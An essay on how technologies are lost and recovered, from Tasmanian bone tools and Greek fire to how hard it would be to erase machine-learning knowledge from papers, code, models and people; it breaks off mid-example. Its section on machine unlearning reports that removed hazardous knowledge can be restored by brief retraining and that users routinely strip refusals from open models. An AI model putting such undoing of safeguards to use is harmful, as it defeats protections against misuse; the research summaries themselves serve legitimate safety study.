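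The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of northwestern Greenland are a clearer case. *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region* (LeMoine and Darwent 2016) reports that the Inughuit were isolated when Europeans first met them in 1818 and had already lost kayaks and bows and arrows. A widely repeated account attributes the loss to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older people who knew how to make them, but that is too late if the kayaks were gone by 1818. Kayaks rarely survive in the ground, so the loss is hard to date, but *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) reports new dates for a kayak found nearby in 1921.

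In the 1860s, migrants from Baffin Island, led by the shaman Qitdlarssuaq, reached the Inughuit and taught them to make kayaks and bows again, so the Inughuit did not have to reinvent what they had lost. They had a lot to relearn. *The cultural evolution of technology* estimates that an instruction manual for the technology of the Central Inuit, a related people in Canada, would run to hundreds of pages.

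Some Pacific islanders lost the skill of building seagoing canoes. The people of the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, must have arrived in seagoing craft, but when the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described the islands in 1912, they had only bamboo catamarans, which were too flimsy to leave the island group and useless for fishing. People on the nearby Banks Islands had also lost the skill and were slowly regaining it. As Henrich points out, neither group lacked materials. It is also hard to argue that islanders had no use for a good canoe.

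### Henrich's model

Henrich wanted to explain how people could lose useful skills without becoming less intelligent. In his model, each learner in a population tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but occasionally someone does better, through luck or a fortunate mistake. A larger population has more of these people, so the next generation has a more skilled person to copy.

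The model assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its spread is β, which measures how much learners differ from one another. The mean of such a curve lies βε above its peak, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. If the peak is at skill level a, the change from one generation to the next follows in four steps:

1. The average skill in the present generation is a + βε.
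2. The best of N people has an expected skill of a + β(ε + ln N).
3. A typical learner who copies that person ends up α below them. The learners' results form another Gumbel curve with the same spread, so their average is a + β(ε + ln N) − α + βε.
4. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives the change:

change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The loss in copying, α, lowers skill, while a larger population raises it. Variation among learners also raises skill, because improvements come from unusual attempts. The effect of population size is logarithmic, so going from 500 learners to 1,000 helps as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000.

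Skill holds steady when the change is zero. Solving for N gives the break-even population:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

A skill that is hard to copy has a high ratio of α to β. With a ratio of 7, the break-even population is exp(6.423), or about 620 people. With a ratio of 10, it is exp(9.423), or about 12,400. The skill with the higher ratio therefore needs about twenty times as many learners to keep it from decaying.

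Henrich started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He excluded children, older people and whichever sex did not practise the skill, which left about 800 learners. A population of that size would slowly improve a skill with a ratio of 7, but would get worse at one with a ratio of 10 until people gave it up for something easier. This fits a puzzle in the archaeological record, where Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. The model also explains why an occasional inventor who revived a lost technique might not help, since their successors would copy it badly and lose it again.

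The ratios of 7 and 10 are illustrations, since nobody has measured α and β for ancient Tasmanian tools. The model shows that a small population could lose a difficult skill in this way, but not that any population did.

### Does population size matter?

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea in a 2013 laboratory experiment, described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. They divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After a video demonstration, each student played 15 rounds of a computer game. In each round, they could try to draw either an arrowhead or a fishing net, which was harder to make but could earn more. A program scored each design by how much food it would catch, and the players then saw their teammates' designs and scores.

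Most players began with tools worse than those in the video. In groups of 8 and 16, the final tools were as good as the demonstration or better. Smaller groups were also more likely to abandon the net altogether:

| Group size | Groups | Ended with arrowheads only | Share | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 53% | 64% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 41% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 17% |
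| 16 | 12 | 1 | 8% | 3% |

The last column comes from a dispute over what the experiment showed. *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups performed worse, because too many of them had given up the net for the number of players they had. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) estimated that a lone player would have an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the end. If each player chose independently, everyone in a group of n would do so with probability 0.8ⁿ, which is 64% for a pair and about 3% for a group of sixteen. The results did not differ significantly from those figures.

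The table shows that a large group was more likely to include at least one person who still made nets, but not that belonging to a large group made anyone better at making them. This effect is less interesting than the one in Henrich's model, but it matters more for erasure, because one remaining practitioner can teach others. Students playing a game for 15 rounds are also a poor substitute for generations of hunters. In other experiments, larger groups did not produce more complex folk tales or paper planes that flew farther.

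In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues disputed both the model and its application to Tasmania. They argued that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were harder to make and should have been lost first if the model were right.

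Vaesen and colleagues' theoretical objection is about who copies whom. In small societies, children learn many skills from a parent, and nobody may seek out the best practitioner. In simulations where everyone copied only a parent, or copied whatever most people did, population size had no effect on skill. They also doubted that people would abandon a tool because their skill declined. A community whose nets used to catch 100 fish a day might be content with 90 or practise more.

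Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original model had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best practitioner only a fraction p of the time, the change in skill becomes

p × [−α + β(ε + ln N)]

This slows the change, but the break-even population stays the same unless p is exactly zero. The reply cites several studies in which young people first learn from their parents and later from more successful hunters or craftspeople. It also argues that skills do not always decline gradually. Someone who forgets how to make a bowstring is left with a useless bow, and soon has no reason to learn how to make arrows.

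Henrich and colleagues have the stronger theoretical argument, since some learning from experts seems likely in most societies. The evidence from real societies is less favourable to them. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Only two found that population size mattered. Four others found that only environmental risk, such as the danger that a food supply would fail, mattered. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a similar tally, in which more than two-thirds of the tests did not support an effect of population size.

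The positive results come mainly from societies that produce their own food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) examined 40 groups of farmers and herders and found richer and more complex toolkits in the larger ones. Mark Collard also co-wrote the critique. Henrich and colleagues object that many of the negative studies used census figures, whereas the model concerns the number of people who share information, including people in neighbouring groups. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can reliably count those people for a prehistoric society. Their reply left Tasmania for a separate paper. The Tasmanian case is too uncertain to be strong evidence, but the Inughuit loss of kayaks does not depend on the model.

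A large society can also have very few people who know a particular skill. Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, modelled populations divided into guilds, each with its own tools and knowledge. Dividing the work allowed a large population to maintain more tools, but the number of tools fluctuated more. When a population varied between 600 and 1,000 people, it had between 2,140 and 2,850 tools if undivided, and between 1,520 and 3,580 if divided into ten guilds. A guild of only ten people sometimes lost everything it knew, so the size of a guild can matter more to a skill's survival than the size of the whole society.

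### Secrecy and Greek fire

Governments sometimes deliberately keep the number of specialists small. From the 670s the Byzantine navy defended Constantinople with Greek fire, a flaming liquid that crews sprayed through tubes at enemy ships and that kept burning on water. Chroniclers credited the invention to Kallinikos, a refugee from Syria. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII told his son never to give it to foreigners, and to say that an angel had revealed it to the first Christian emperor.

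The historian Alex Roland argued in 1992 that the Byzantines also divided the knowledge of Greek fire, so that few people understood the whole weapon. This seems to have protected the secret well. In 812 the Bulgars captured 36 of the tubes and a supply of the liquid, but no source reports that they used them. But dividing the knowledge would also have made it easy to lose, because the death of a few specialists could leave the others with parts they did not know how to combine. Greek fire seems to have played no part in the defence of Constantinople in 1204, when crusaders took the city.

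Greek fire, an incendiary weapon used by the Byzantines, is probably the best-known case of erasure, since nobody today knows the exact recipe. Secrecy may not fully explain the loss, because the empire may also have lost access to the oil it needed. In the early 2000s the historian John Haldon and his collaborators built a working apparatus that used crude oil and threw a jet of flame more than ten metres. They could not prove that the Byzantines had used the same method, but they reproduced the effect. The ability to set fire to a ship from a distance survived the loss of the recipe because other people could approach the same problem with different knowledge.

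### When nobody needs the skill

Roman concrete went out of use even though no one hid how to make it. Builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a material that could set under water, and used it for harbours and the dome of the Pantheon. After the western empire collapsed, few patrons could pay for buildings on that scale, and crews had little reason to train successors. The loss was gradual and incomplete, since masons continued to use lime mortar and some still added ash or crushed brick.

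The main written account survived. The architect Vitruvius had described the ingredients and their proportions in the first century BC, and medieval scribes copied his book. For centuries, however, its readers had no large harbours to build and no experienced crew to show them how. In the 1750s the engineer John Smeaton experimented with limes that set under water for a lighthouse off the English coast, and his work helped start the development of modern cement.

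Vitruvius may also have left out the use of quicklime, which heats up when it meets water. In 2023 Linda Seymour, Admir Masic and colleagues presented evidence that Roman builders added it to their concrete. Lumps of lime left in the concrete could later dissolve and seal cracks. Vitruvius describes lime that workers had already combined with water. His book preserved most of the method, but a reader who followed it exactly might have made a different concrete. By the time researchers noticed the difference, builders had been making good concrete by other methods for well over a century.

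Japan never forgot how to make firearms, but its case is sometimes mentioned alongside these. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making large numbers of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then turned back to the sword. In his account, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking to a few places, and the warrior class thought guns undignified. Perrin hoped the example would encourage people who wanted to abandon nuclear weapons.

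Historians have objected to almost every part of Perrin's account of Japan giving up guns. The long peace under the Tokugawa would have reduced orders for guns whatever warriors thought of them. Lords kept guns in their armouries and retained men who could use them. In a 2009 article, the historian David Howell described how common guns were in the countryside, where farmers used them against animals that ate their crops. Japan mostly stopped improving its guns, but some of what Perrin called a choice resulted from a lack of wars. At most this was relinquishment, and it lasted only while the country was at peace and could keep foreign powers at a distance.

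### What writing and printing change

When these technologies disappeared, few people knew how to make them, and in most cases those people had stopped training successors. The Tasmanians, the Inughuit and the people of the Torres Islands had no writing, so a skill was lost when the last person who had it died. The Byzantines could write, but the secrecy that protected Greek fire also limited the number of copies of the instructions. Neither Byzantine secrecy nor the decline of Roman building depended on a small population.

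Outside contact largely explains which communities recovered their lost technologies. The Inughuit regained the kayak because other Inuit still made it, while the Tasmanians had nobody to learn from. Today almost every community has contact with others, so a local loss is easy to repair. But if every community lost a technology at once, no migrants could bring it back, and people would have to rely on written records and surviving objects. For example, Tongan weavers lost a sophisticated technique after Europeans arrived, and Henrich and colleagues report that a tattered old museum specimen allowed people to begin reconstructing it.

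Writing lets knowledge survive a gap in teaching, as Vitruvius's book did, and printing makes it much less likely that every copy will disappear. In 1791 Thomas Jefferson argued for protecting old American state papers this way, by making enough copies to put them "beyond the reach of accident" rather than locking them in vaults. If each copy of a book has a 1% chance of surviving some long period, independently of the others, the chance of losing every copy is 95% with five manuscripts and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 printed copies. None of the lost technologies covered here had a detailed printed description when people stopped making it.

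Printing does less to protect knowledge that passes from teacher to student without being written down. A thousand copies of Vitruvius would all have left out the quicklime, just as a thousand copies of the Fogbank records would have left out the impurity. Printing also doesn't help with knowledge that its owners refuse to publish. A trade secret shared by a few dozen employees can be lost the way Greek fire was, even in a country of hundreds of millions.

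Jefferson's argument also assumes that copies are lost by accident. Fire and damp destroy copies independently of one another, so the chance of losing every copy falls quickly as the number of copies grows. An adversary trying to erase a technology would search for the remaining copies, so their fates would no longer be independent. The number of copies would then matter less than whether some were in places the adversary could not find or reach.

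## The written record of machine learning: papers, code, textbooks and models

Anyone who wanted to destroy the explicit knowledge of machine learning would first have to find all the copies, many of which are public. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a website where anyone can read them for free. Its *Article statistics for 2025* list 136,823 new papers in computer science, and another 15,395 whose main subject was a neighbouring field. Many of these have nothing to do with AI. The company MoClaw counted papers in only three categories, which cover AI, machine learning and language, and found 17,635 in 2018 and 114,888 in 2025. The growth is real, though the count probably includes some papers more than once, because authors can list a paper in several categories.

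A person who wanted to train a language model could ignore nearly all of these papers, since most report small improvements or new applications. But authors usually summarise the methods they build on, so thousands of these papers contain a usable description of how to train a network. The papers tend to omit routine decisions and failed attempts, some of which only practitioners know. The companies with the most capable models omit much more. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or training method.

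Public code fills some of the gaps, because a computer cannot run a vague instruction. Much of it is on GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects. FAUN.dev, a site for software developers, reports that GitHub had 395 million public projects in 2025, and 4.3 million projects related to AI. Many of the AI projects use models rather than build them. According to GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, more than 1.1 million public projects use software kits for language models, but these kits mostly connect a program to a model that someone else made.

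The code needed to build a model is in far fewer projects. One is PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to define and train networks. Anyone can read its code, though its developers seldom explain there why they chose one setting over another. On Nvidia's chips, PyTorch relies on Nvidia's libraries for the fastest arithmetic, and Nvidia does not publish the source code of all of them. Someone with only the public code could still train a model on an ordinary processor, but much more slowly.

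Textbooks and courses explain the reasons behind the methods. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, is free to read online and starts with the algebra and probability a beginner needs. It teaches how to train a network but doesn't cover the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, which appeared a year later. Newer textbooks do, and some university courses go further. Stanford's *Language Modeling from Scratch* puts its lectures and assignments online. Students write their own program for cutting text into tokens, then their own transformer and training program. Later assignments cover training on several chips, choosing a model's size, filtering web pages and reinforcement learning. A course like this cannot teach what goes wrong on thousands of chips, because no university can give its students that many to practise on.

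Finished models are the newest part of the record. Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 of them in late October 2026. AI World (2025) calculated that the first million took more than 1,000 days to accumulate and the second took 335. Most are variants that few people use. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Some developers, including those of Apertus and Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publish the training data as well as the weights. Hugging Face now provides Ai2 with nearly two petabytes of storage, or about two million gigabytes (Ai2, 2026).

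### The transformer in many places

The history of a single idea shows how much of this record overlaps. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper of about fifteen pages. Its central formula is

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For every token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The formula multiplies one token's query by the keys of the other tokens to give each of them a score. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, stops the scores from becoming too large. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. The network uses these fractions as weights in an average of the values, so tokens with higher scores contribute more to the result.

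The paper also gives the size of each model, the training settings, and the training time for the smaller model, which was twelve hours on eight processors. A reader who already knew how to train neural networks could build a working translation program from it. But the paper's design includes a step after each block of the network to keep the numbers in a stable range, and later researchers found that training is more reliable with that step before the block. Someone who had only the original paper would have to rediscover this.

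Most other accounts of the transformer include the correction, or can be read without the paper:

- *The Annotated Transformer* (2018), by Alexander Rush of Harvard, reproduces the paper with about 400 lines of working code between its paragraphs.
- *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook that Dan Jurafsky and James Martin keep online as a free draft, explains the design to students of linguistics and computing.
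- PyTorch has included a ready-made transformer since 2019.
- Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, recorded a lecture in 2023 that starts from an empty file and ends about two hours later with a small working GPT.

In February 2026 Karpathy reduced the method to microgpt, a 200-line Python program that needs no external libraries. It contains everything needed to train a tiny transformer and generate text with it, including the calculation of how each weight affects the loss. It would fill about four printed pages.

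A competent programmer could recover the transformer from any one of these. They were also made for readers with different backgrounds, so someone who had all of them would depend less on other sources surviving. Rush's version helps someone who finds the mathematics hard to follow, while a textbook helps someone who has never trained a network. People who write new explanations of the transformer usually run the code, so they notice when something is wrong, whereas medieval scribes who copied Vitruvius could pass on his omissions and add mistakes of their own.

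### Archives built to last

A few organisations store code so that it will outlast the companies that host it. On 2 February 2020 GitHub took a snapshot of its active public projects. That July it placed the snapshot, 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film, in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard. The film stores data as tiny black and white patterns, and its manufacturer, Piql, expects it to last 1,000 years. A future reader would need a light source, a way to magnify and scan the film, and a program to decode the patterns. The archive includes a guide in ordinary writing that explains how to do this.

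This collection, the Arctic Code Vault, contains a good deal of what a builder would need. PyTorch and OpenAI's code for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, were already on GitHub when the snapshot was taken. But GitHub left out non-text files larger than 100 kilobytes, which excluded the weights of almost any useful language model. The snapshot also came a few months before OpenAI announced GPT-3. A reader who recovered the film could learn to build models roughly as people did in 2019, but would have to work out the later improvements alone.

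Software Heritage, which the French computing institute Inria started in 2016 and UNESCO supports, continually collects public code from GitHub and other hosts, along with the history of changes. By 2025 it held more than 20 billion distinct files from more than 300 million projects. It uses ordinary disks and commercial cloud storage, and works with institutions in other countries that run full copies. The disks aren't designed to last as long as archival film, so the collection will survive only as long as somebody replaces them and pays for the electricity.

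Both archives protect well against neglect or the bankruptcy of a host, but less well against an adversary, because their locations are public. A forgotten hard drive in a cupboard might be harder to destroy than a famous vault. All of arXiv would fit on one large drive, and arXiv allows bulk downloads of its papers.

### How much the number of copies helps

The calculation for manuscripts and printed books treated each loss as independent of the others. For n copies, each with a probability p of being lost, the chance that at least one survives is

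1 − pⁿ

Suppose that a single event could also destroy all the copies at once, and that its probability is c. The chance that a copy survives becomes

(1 − c)(1 − pⁿ)

The following table keeps the 99% chance of losing each copy on its own:

| Copies | No common cause | 1% chance of a common cause | 10% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 62.8% | 57.1% |
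| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 99.0% | 90.0% |

When only a few copies exist, separate accidents will probably destroy them all anyway, so the risk of a single event destroying every copy hardly matters. Beyond about a thousand copies, that risk is almost the only one that matters, and making another 999,000 copies does not reduce it.

Storing copies in different forms protects them much more than adding copies in the same form. Suppose there are many copies on internet hosts, many on unplugged drives and many in printed books, and that each form has a 10% chance of being wiped out by a separate event. The chance of losing everything is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A few hundred printed textbooks could therefore add more safety than a million more downloads. This calculation assumes that the three events are independent. An adversary could cause all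 three, but would have to succeed at three very different tasks.

Downloadable models have enormous download counts, but these don't measure how many copies exist. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, reports about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models from Hugging Face in 2026. Across all platforms, including the Chinese host ModelScope, the total was more than 3 billion. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, including requests from automated systems. A program that fetches a model a hundred times a day for testing, and deletes it each time, adds a hundred downloads a day but leaves no lasting copy.

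Even by a very low estimate, a popular model has many lasting copies. In late October 2026, Hugging Face listed 7.52 million downloads of one model, Qwen3.8-27B. If only one download in ten thousand left a lasting copy, there would be about 750 copies. If each had a 99% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing them all would be about 1 in 1,900. The main risk is again that something the copies have in common could cause them to be lost together.

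### What the copies have in common

Most people reach the record through a few companies. On 17 August 2026, programmers around the world could not save work to GitHub for more than seven hours, according to 新智元 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet. The outage does not appear to have destroyed any code. Git, the standard tool for working with GitHub, normally gives everyone who downloads a project its complete history, so programmers who had already downloaded a project still had a usable copy. If GitHub shut down permanently, many obscure projects would disappear, but PyTorch would survive on a vast number of other machines.

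An attack through software could do more damage than an outage. Most of the world's computers run one of a few operating systems, which download updates automatically. A malicious update could in principle erase files on a large share of connected machines, including the private copies people would rely on if a host like GitHub were lost. It could not reach an unplugged drive, but the drive's owner would still need a clean computer to read it and would have to know that connecting to the internet was dangerous.

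Almost every digital copy also depends on electricity and on machines that can read it. A short power cut does no lasting harm, since disks keep their contents when they are off. Over decades, drives fail and flash memory can lose its charge, so somebody has to keep copying the files onto new devices. Formats can also become obsolete while the disks are intact. In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, a survey of England, by publishing a modern version on laser discs. Within about fifteen years hardly any working machines could play the discs, although people could still read the original book. Specialists had to write software that imitated the old computer.

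Printed textbooks avoid most of these problems. They contain the mathematics and enough short programs to start again, though not the weights of models or millions of lines of code. They are scattered among libraries, offices and homes, and no central index lists the private copies. If the world lost electricity for so long that only the books remained, nobody could train a model until the power returned anyway.

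### Models that can explain how to make models

A downloaded language model differs from other records because a reader can ask it questions. Developers train these models on text that includes machine learning papers, textbooks and code. In 2024, for example, the BigCode project, led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, assembled a training collection from Software Heritage's archive, which was built to preserve software. The project used this collection, along with other sources, to train StarCoder2, a family of models that write code.

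A good model can explain the attention formula, write a training program and suggest why the loss has stopped falling. It can also adjust an explanation to what the reader already knows. This makes up for some of what a single paper leaves out, since a reader can ask about an unfamiliar term instead of finding the paper that introduced it. The downloaded files also include a short configuration file, which usually lists the number of layers and their sizes, and the program that runs the model specifies how they fit together. An engineer could therefore work out the design from the files even if every paper about it had disappeared. The files would not show how the developers chose the training data or what they had tried before.

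Such a model can be small enough to hide. *Four weeks of open weights* (lvwerra, 2026) lists a compressed model with 27 billion weights that runs on a laptop and, at 3.9 gigabytes, would fit on a DVD. Compressing a model this much makes it somewhat less accurate, and any model can produce a plausible but false detail. Errors in code are often easy to catch because the program crashes or the loss doesn't fall, but an error about which training text works best might take weeks and a lot of compute to notice.

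Most downloads are of models that would be poor at teaching people how to build AI. The median downloaded model in 2025 had only 406 million weights, according to Hugging Face, and many models of that size do narrow jobs such as search or tagging documents. The larger open models are more useful, and *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026) put them two to five months behind the best closed ones, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026). The gap was wider on a test of scientific work, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. An open model is therefore a better guide to established methods than to unpublished research.

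Modified copies of these models also circulate under other names. By March 2026, other people had made more than 113,000 models by modifying members of the Qwen family, and deleting every file named Qwen would miss many of them. A modified version usually keeps most of what the original had learned.

### Removing knowledge from models

If models store the knowledge, an adversary might try to remove it from them. Researchers have studied this problem, known as machine unlearning, mainly to protect privacy and copyright and to keep models from being used to make weapons. A developer can retrain a model from scratch without certain documents, which is expensive, or adjust the finished weights so that the model performs badly on a chosen topic.

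*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argued that neither method delivers what people often expect. Removing a document does not remove everything a model could infer from the rest of its training text. If a model is prevented from producing an answer, the information may still be in its weights. The first problem is especially serious for machine learning, because many documents explain the same ideas. A developer who removed *Attention Is All You Need* from the training text would leave in thousands of other descriptions of the transformer.

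Experiments have confirmed the second problem. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, 2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly unlearned. The models then recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on the other facts, which were not in the retraining data, so the information must still have been in the weights. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Jakub Łucki and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge that one leading method had supposedly removed.

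Keeping the knowledge out from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on what remained. The models contained little knowledge of the subject but did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. This held through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing topic, far longer than with earlier methods. But the models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it into a question, so giving a filtered model a textbook would make up for much of what it lacks.

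Later researchers have tried to remove knowledge without finding every relevant document. Igor Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on Wikipedia so that most of what it learned about biology went into a reserved set of weights, which they then set to zero. Restoring the knowledge took about seven times as many training steps as after a standard unlearning method. This is a real improvement, but it only delays someone who has the right text.

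Machine learning would probably be harder to remove from a model than hazardous biology, because it consists largely of algebra, statistics and ordinary programming, and a model without these would be much less useful. Developers could instead train a model to refuse questions about building AI, but users of downloadable models routinely undo refusals. In October 2026 Hugging Face listed a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash labelled "uncensored", which its maker had last updated about a day after DeepSeek last updated the original.

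All these methods also require control of the weights. A company can replace the model behind its own website overnight, possibly without users noticing, but it cannot change a copy already saved on somebody's private disk. The person who saved it would have to install the altered version, and would have little reason to if the main difference was that it contained less knowledge.

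## The people who know how to build AI

If an adversary destroyed every paper, program and model, the people who had learned from them would remain. The largest published figures count people who have signed up to learn about AI or who use it at work. Most of them could not build a model, so these figures don't show that millions of people can.

### How many people could do it

Some of the largest numbers come from online courses. *How Coursera is Adapting to AI-Driven Change* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Coursera, an American online course company, recorded 5.4 million enrolments in generative AI courses in 2025. Axios' *Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant* (2026) reports that the pace rose in 2026 to one enrolment every three seconds. That rate would make about 10.5 million a year. One person can enrol many times, and few learners seem to get far. In 2025 Coursera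 announced that learners had enrolled more than 10 million times since ChatGPT appeared and had spent more than 10 million hours learning, which is about an hour per enrolment and too little time to learn to train a neural network. Zawya reported that 80% of the enrolments in the Middle East and North Africa were at beginner level.

The world had 48.4 million software developers in the third quarter of 2025, according to SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025). That is a reasonable upper limit on the number of people who could pick up the basics quickly. Hugging Face had 13 million users in the same year, but that total includes people who have only downloaded a model as well as those who train them.

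Employment figures are more useful because they come with a definition of the work. For *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) trained a program to pick out job advertisements for people who design, train, adapt, scale up or deploy AI systems. They multiplied the share of such advertisements in each occupation by the number of people working in it, and estimated that the United States has about 519,000 of these workers. An older method from the same research centre counted whole occupations and gave nearly 28 million. Even the smaller figure includes project managers and people who build applications on top of somebody else's model. The estimate also relies on existing jobs resembling advertised ones.

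*Technical Tiers* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, found about 1.6 million technical AI workers in 31 countries, using data from 2024. The countries are India and members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Interface used a language model to sort 1,000 profiles from each country by skill. Specialists in deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks, made up 27% of the sample in South Korea and less everywhere else. If every country had matched South Korea, there would be about 430,000 specialists, so the real number is probably well below that. The sorting was only 80% accurate in a test on 100 profiles. A worldwide total could be about twice as high, because the 31 countries don't include China, where Interface places nearly half of the world's AI experts.

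Researchers leave a clearer trail because they sign their papers. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, identified 569,869 different authors of AI papers on arXiv between 2010 and 2025. About 308,600 people published there in all of computer science in 2025 alone. The three main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, usually report papers and reviewers rather than authors:

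- NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026).
- ICML received 26,600 in 2026, according to *Rejoinder* (2026).
- ICLR received 19,525 in 2026, and 18,054 people reviewed them, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026).

A recent computer science paper on arXiv has 4.75 authors on average. At that rate, the NeurIPS submissions of 2026 would list about 146,000 names, many of them repeated. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports much shorter lists of reviewers for 2025, with 20,518 at NeurIPS and 18,325 at ICLR. Some people were on both lists, and not every reviewer is an expert, because the conferences increasingly ask authors to review in return for submitting. Many of the experts have never trained a large model, since a good paper can be about theory or about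 a network that fits on one processor.

The only staff figures for frontier AI are for whole companies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. Many of them work in sales or on products. Epoch AI, which collects such figures, warns that they are hard to compare because a company like Google has many employees whose work is only partly about AI. A frontier team can be much smaller than a frontier company. Stanford HAI, a research institute, traced the careers of more than 200 researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek. If twenty companies at or near the frontier each had 200 to 1,000 people working on training, the world would have 4,000 to 20,000 such people.

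| Level | Closest counts | Rough number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small model | 1.6 million technical AI workers in 31 countries, plus students and people in China | One million to a few million |
| Reproducing a model of a few years ago | Fewer than 430,000 deep learning specialists in the same countries | Tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand |
| Building a frontier model | Staff of the leading companies | 4,000 to 20,000 |

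The last column is guesswork, especially in the middle row, because most deep learning specialists adapt existing models and have never trained one from scratch. Still, the levels are so far apart that better data probably wouldn't change their order. "Millions of trained people" is a fair description of only the lowest level. The top level has a few hundred times fewer people, and most of them work for a small number of companies.

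### What people learn from large training runs

Much of what frontier staff know is about problems that appear only at scale. In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3. Its training is unusually well documented because the engineers published their logbook. They used 992 processors for about two months, and the run made progress only a little more than half the time. According to sam.onl (2026), a researcher's website, the engineers restarted the run manually 35 times and had to take more than 100 machines out of service.

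Some of these stops happened because the loss shot up and did not come down again, with no hardware fault. The engineers would then go back to a saved copy of the model, make training change the weights in smaller steps, and try again. They had to decide which copy was healthy, since the trouble could begin well before it showed in the loss, and how long to wait, since some spikes go away on their own. The builders of GLM-130B, a Chinese model from the same year, saw spikes become more frequent as training went on, and while some recovered, others ruined the run.

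Anyone can read these logs, and ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), an online handbook, recommends them as some of the best sources on instability and on choosing training settings. Readers can learn what the engineers tried and whether it worked, but it is harder to learn from a log what a healthy run looks like or which of many odd-looking graphs needs attention.

Part of this skill has since been automated. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors, the run had 419 failures in 54 days, or one every three hours, and automatic systems dealt with 99% of them. Another part can now be taught in half a day. In August 2026 Argonne National Laboratory (2026) gave a lecture for people who knew supercomputers but might never have trained a language model. It covered saving copies, restarting automatically and making the best use of each processor hour, which a few engineers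 had learned painfully in 2021, and it used lessons from runs on the laboratory's own machines.

Judging small experiments has been harder to make routine. No company can afford to try every idea at full size, so researchers test ideas on small models and guess which will still help on a large one. The engineers who built OPT-175B listed this method's limits among their main lessons in a talk for @Scale, an engineering conference series.

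An invented example shows how a good test can give the wrong answer. Let x be the amount of compute relative to the small tests, and suppose that two training recipes reduce the avoidable part of the loss as follows:

recipe A: x^(−0.05)

recipe B: 1.03 × x^(−0.06)

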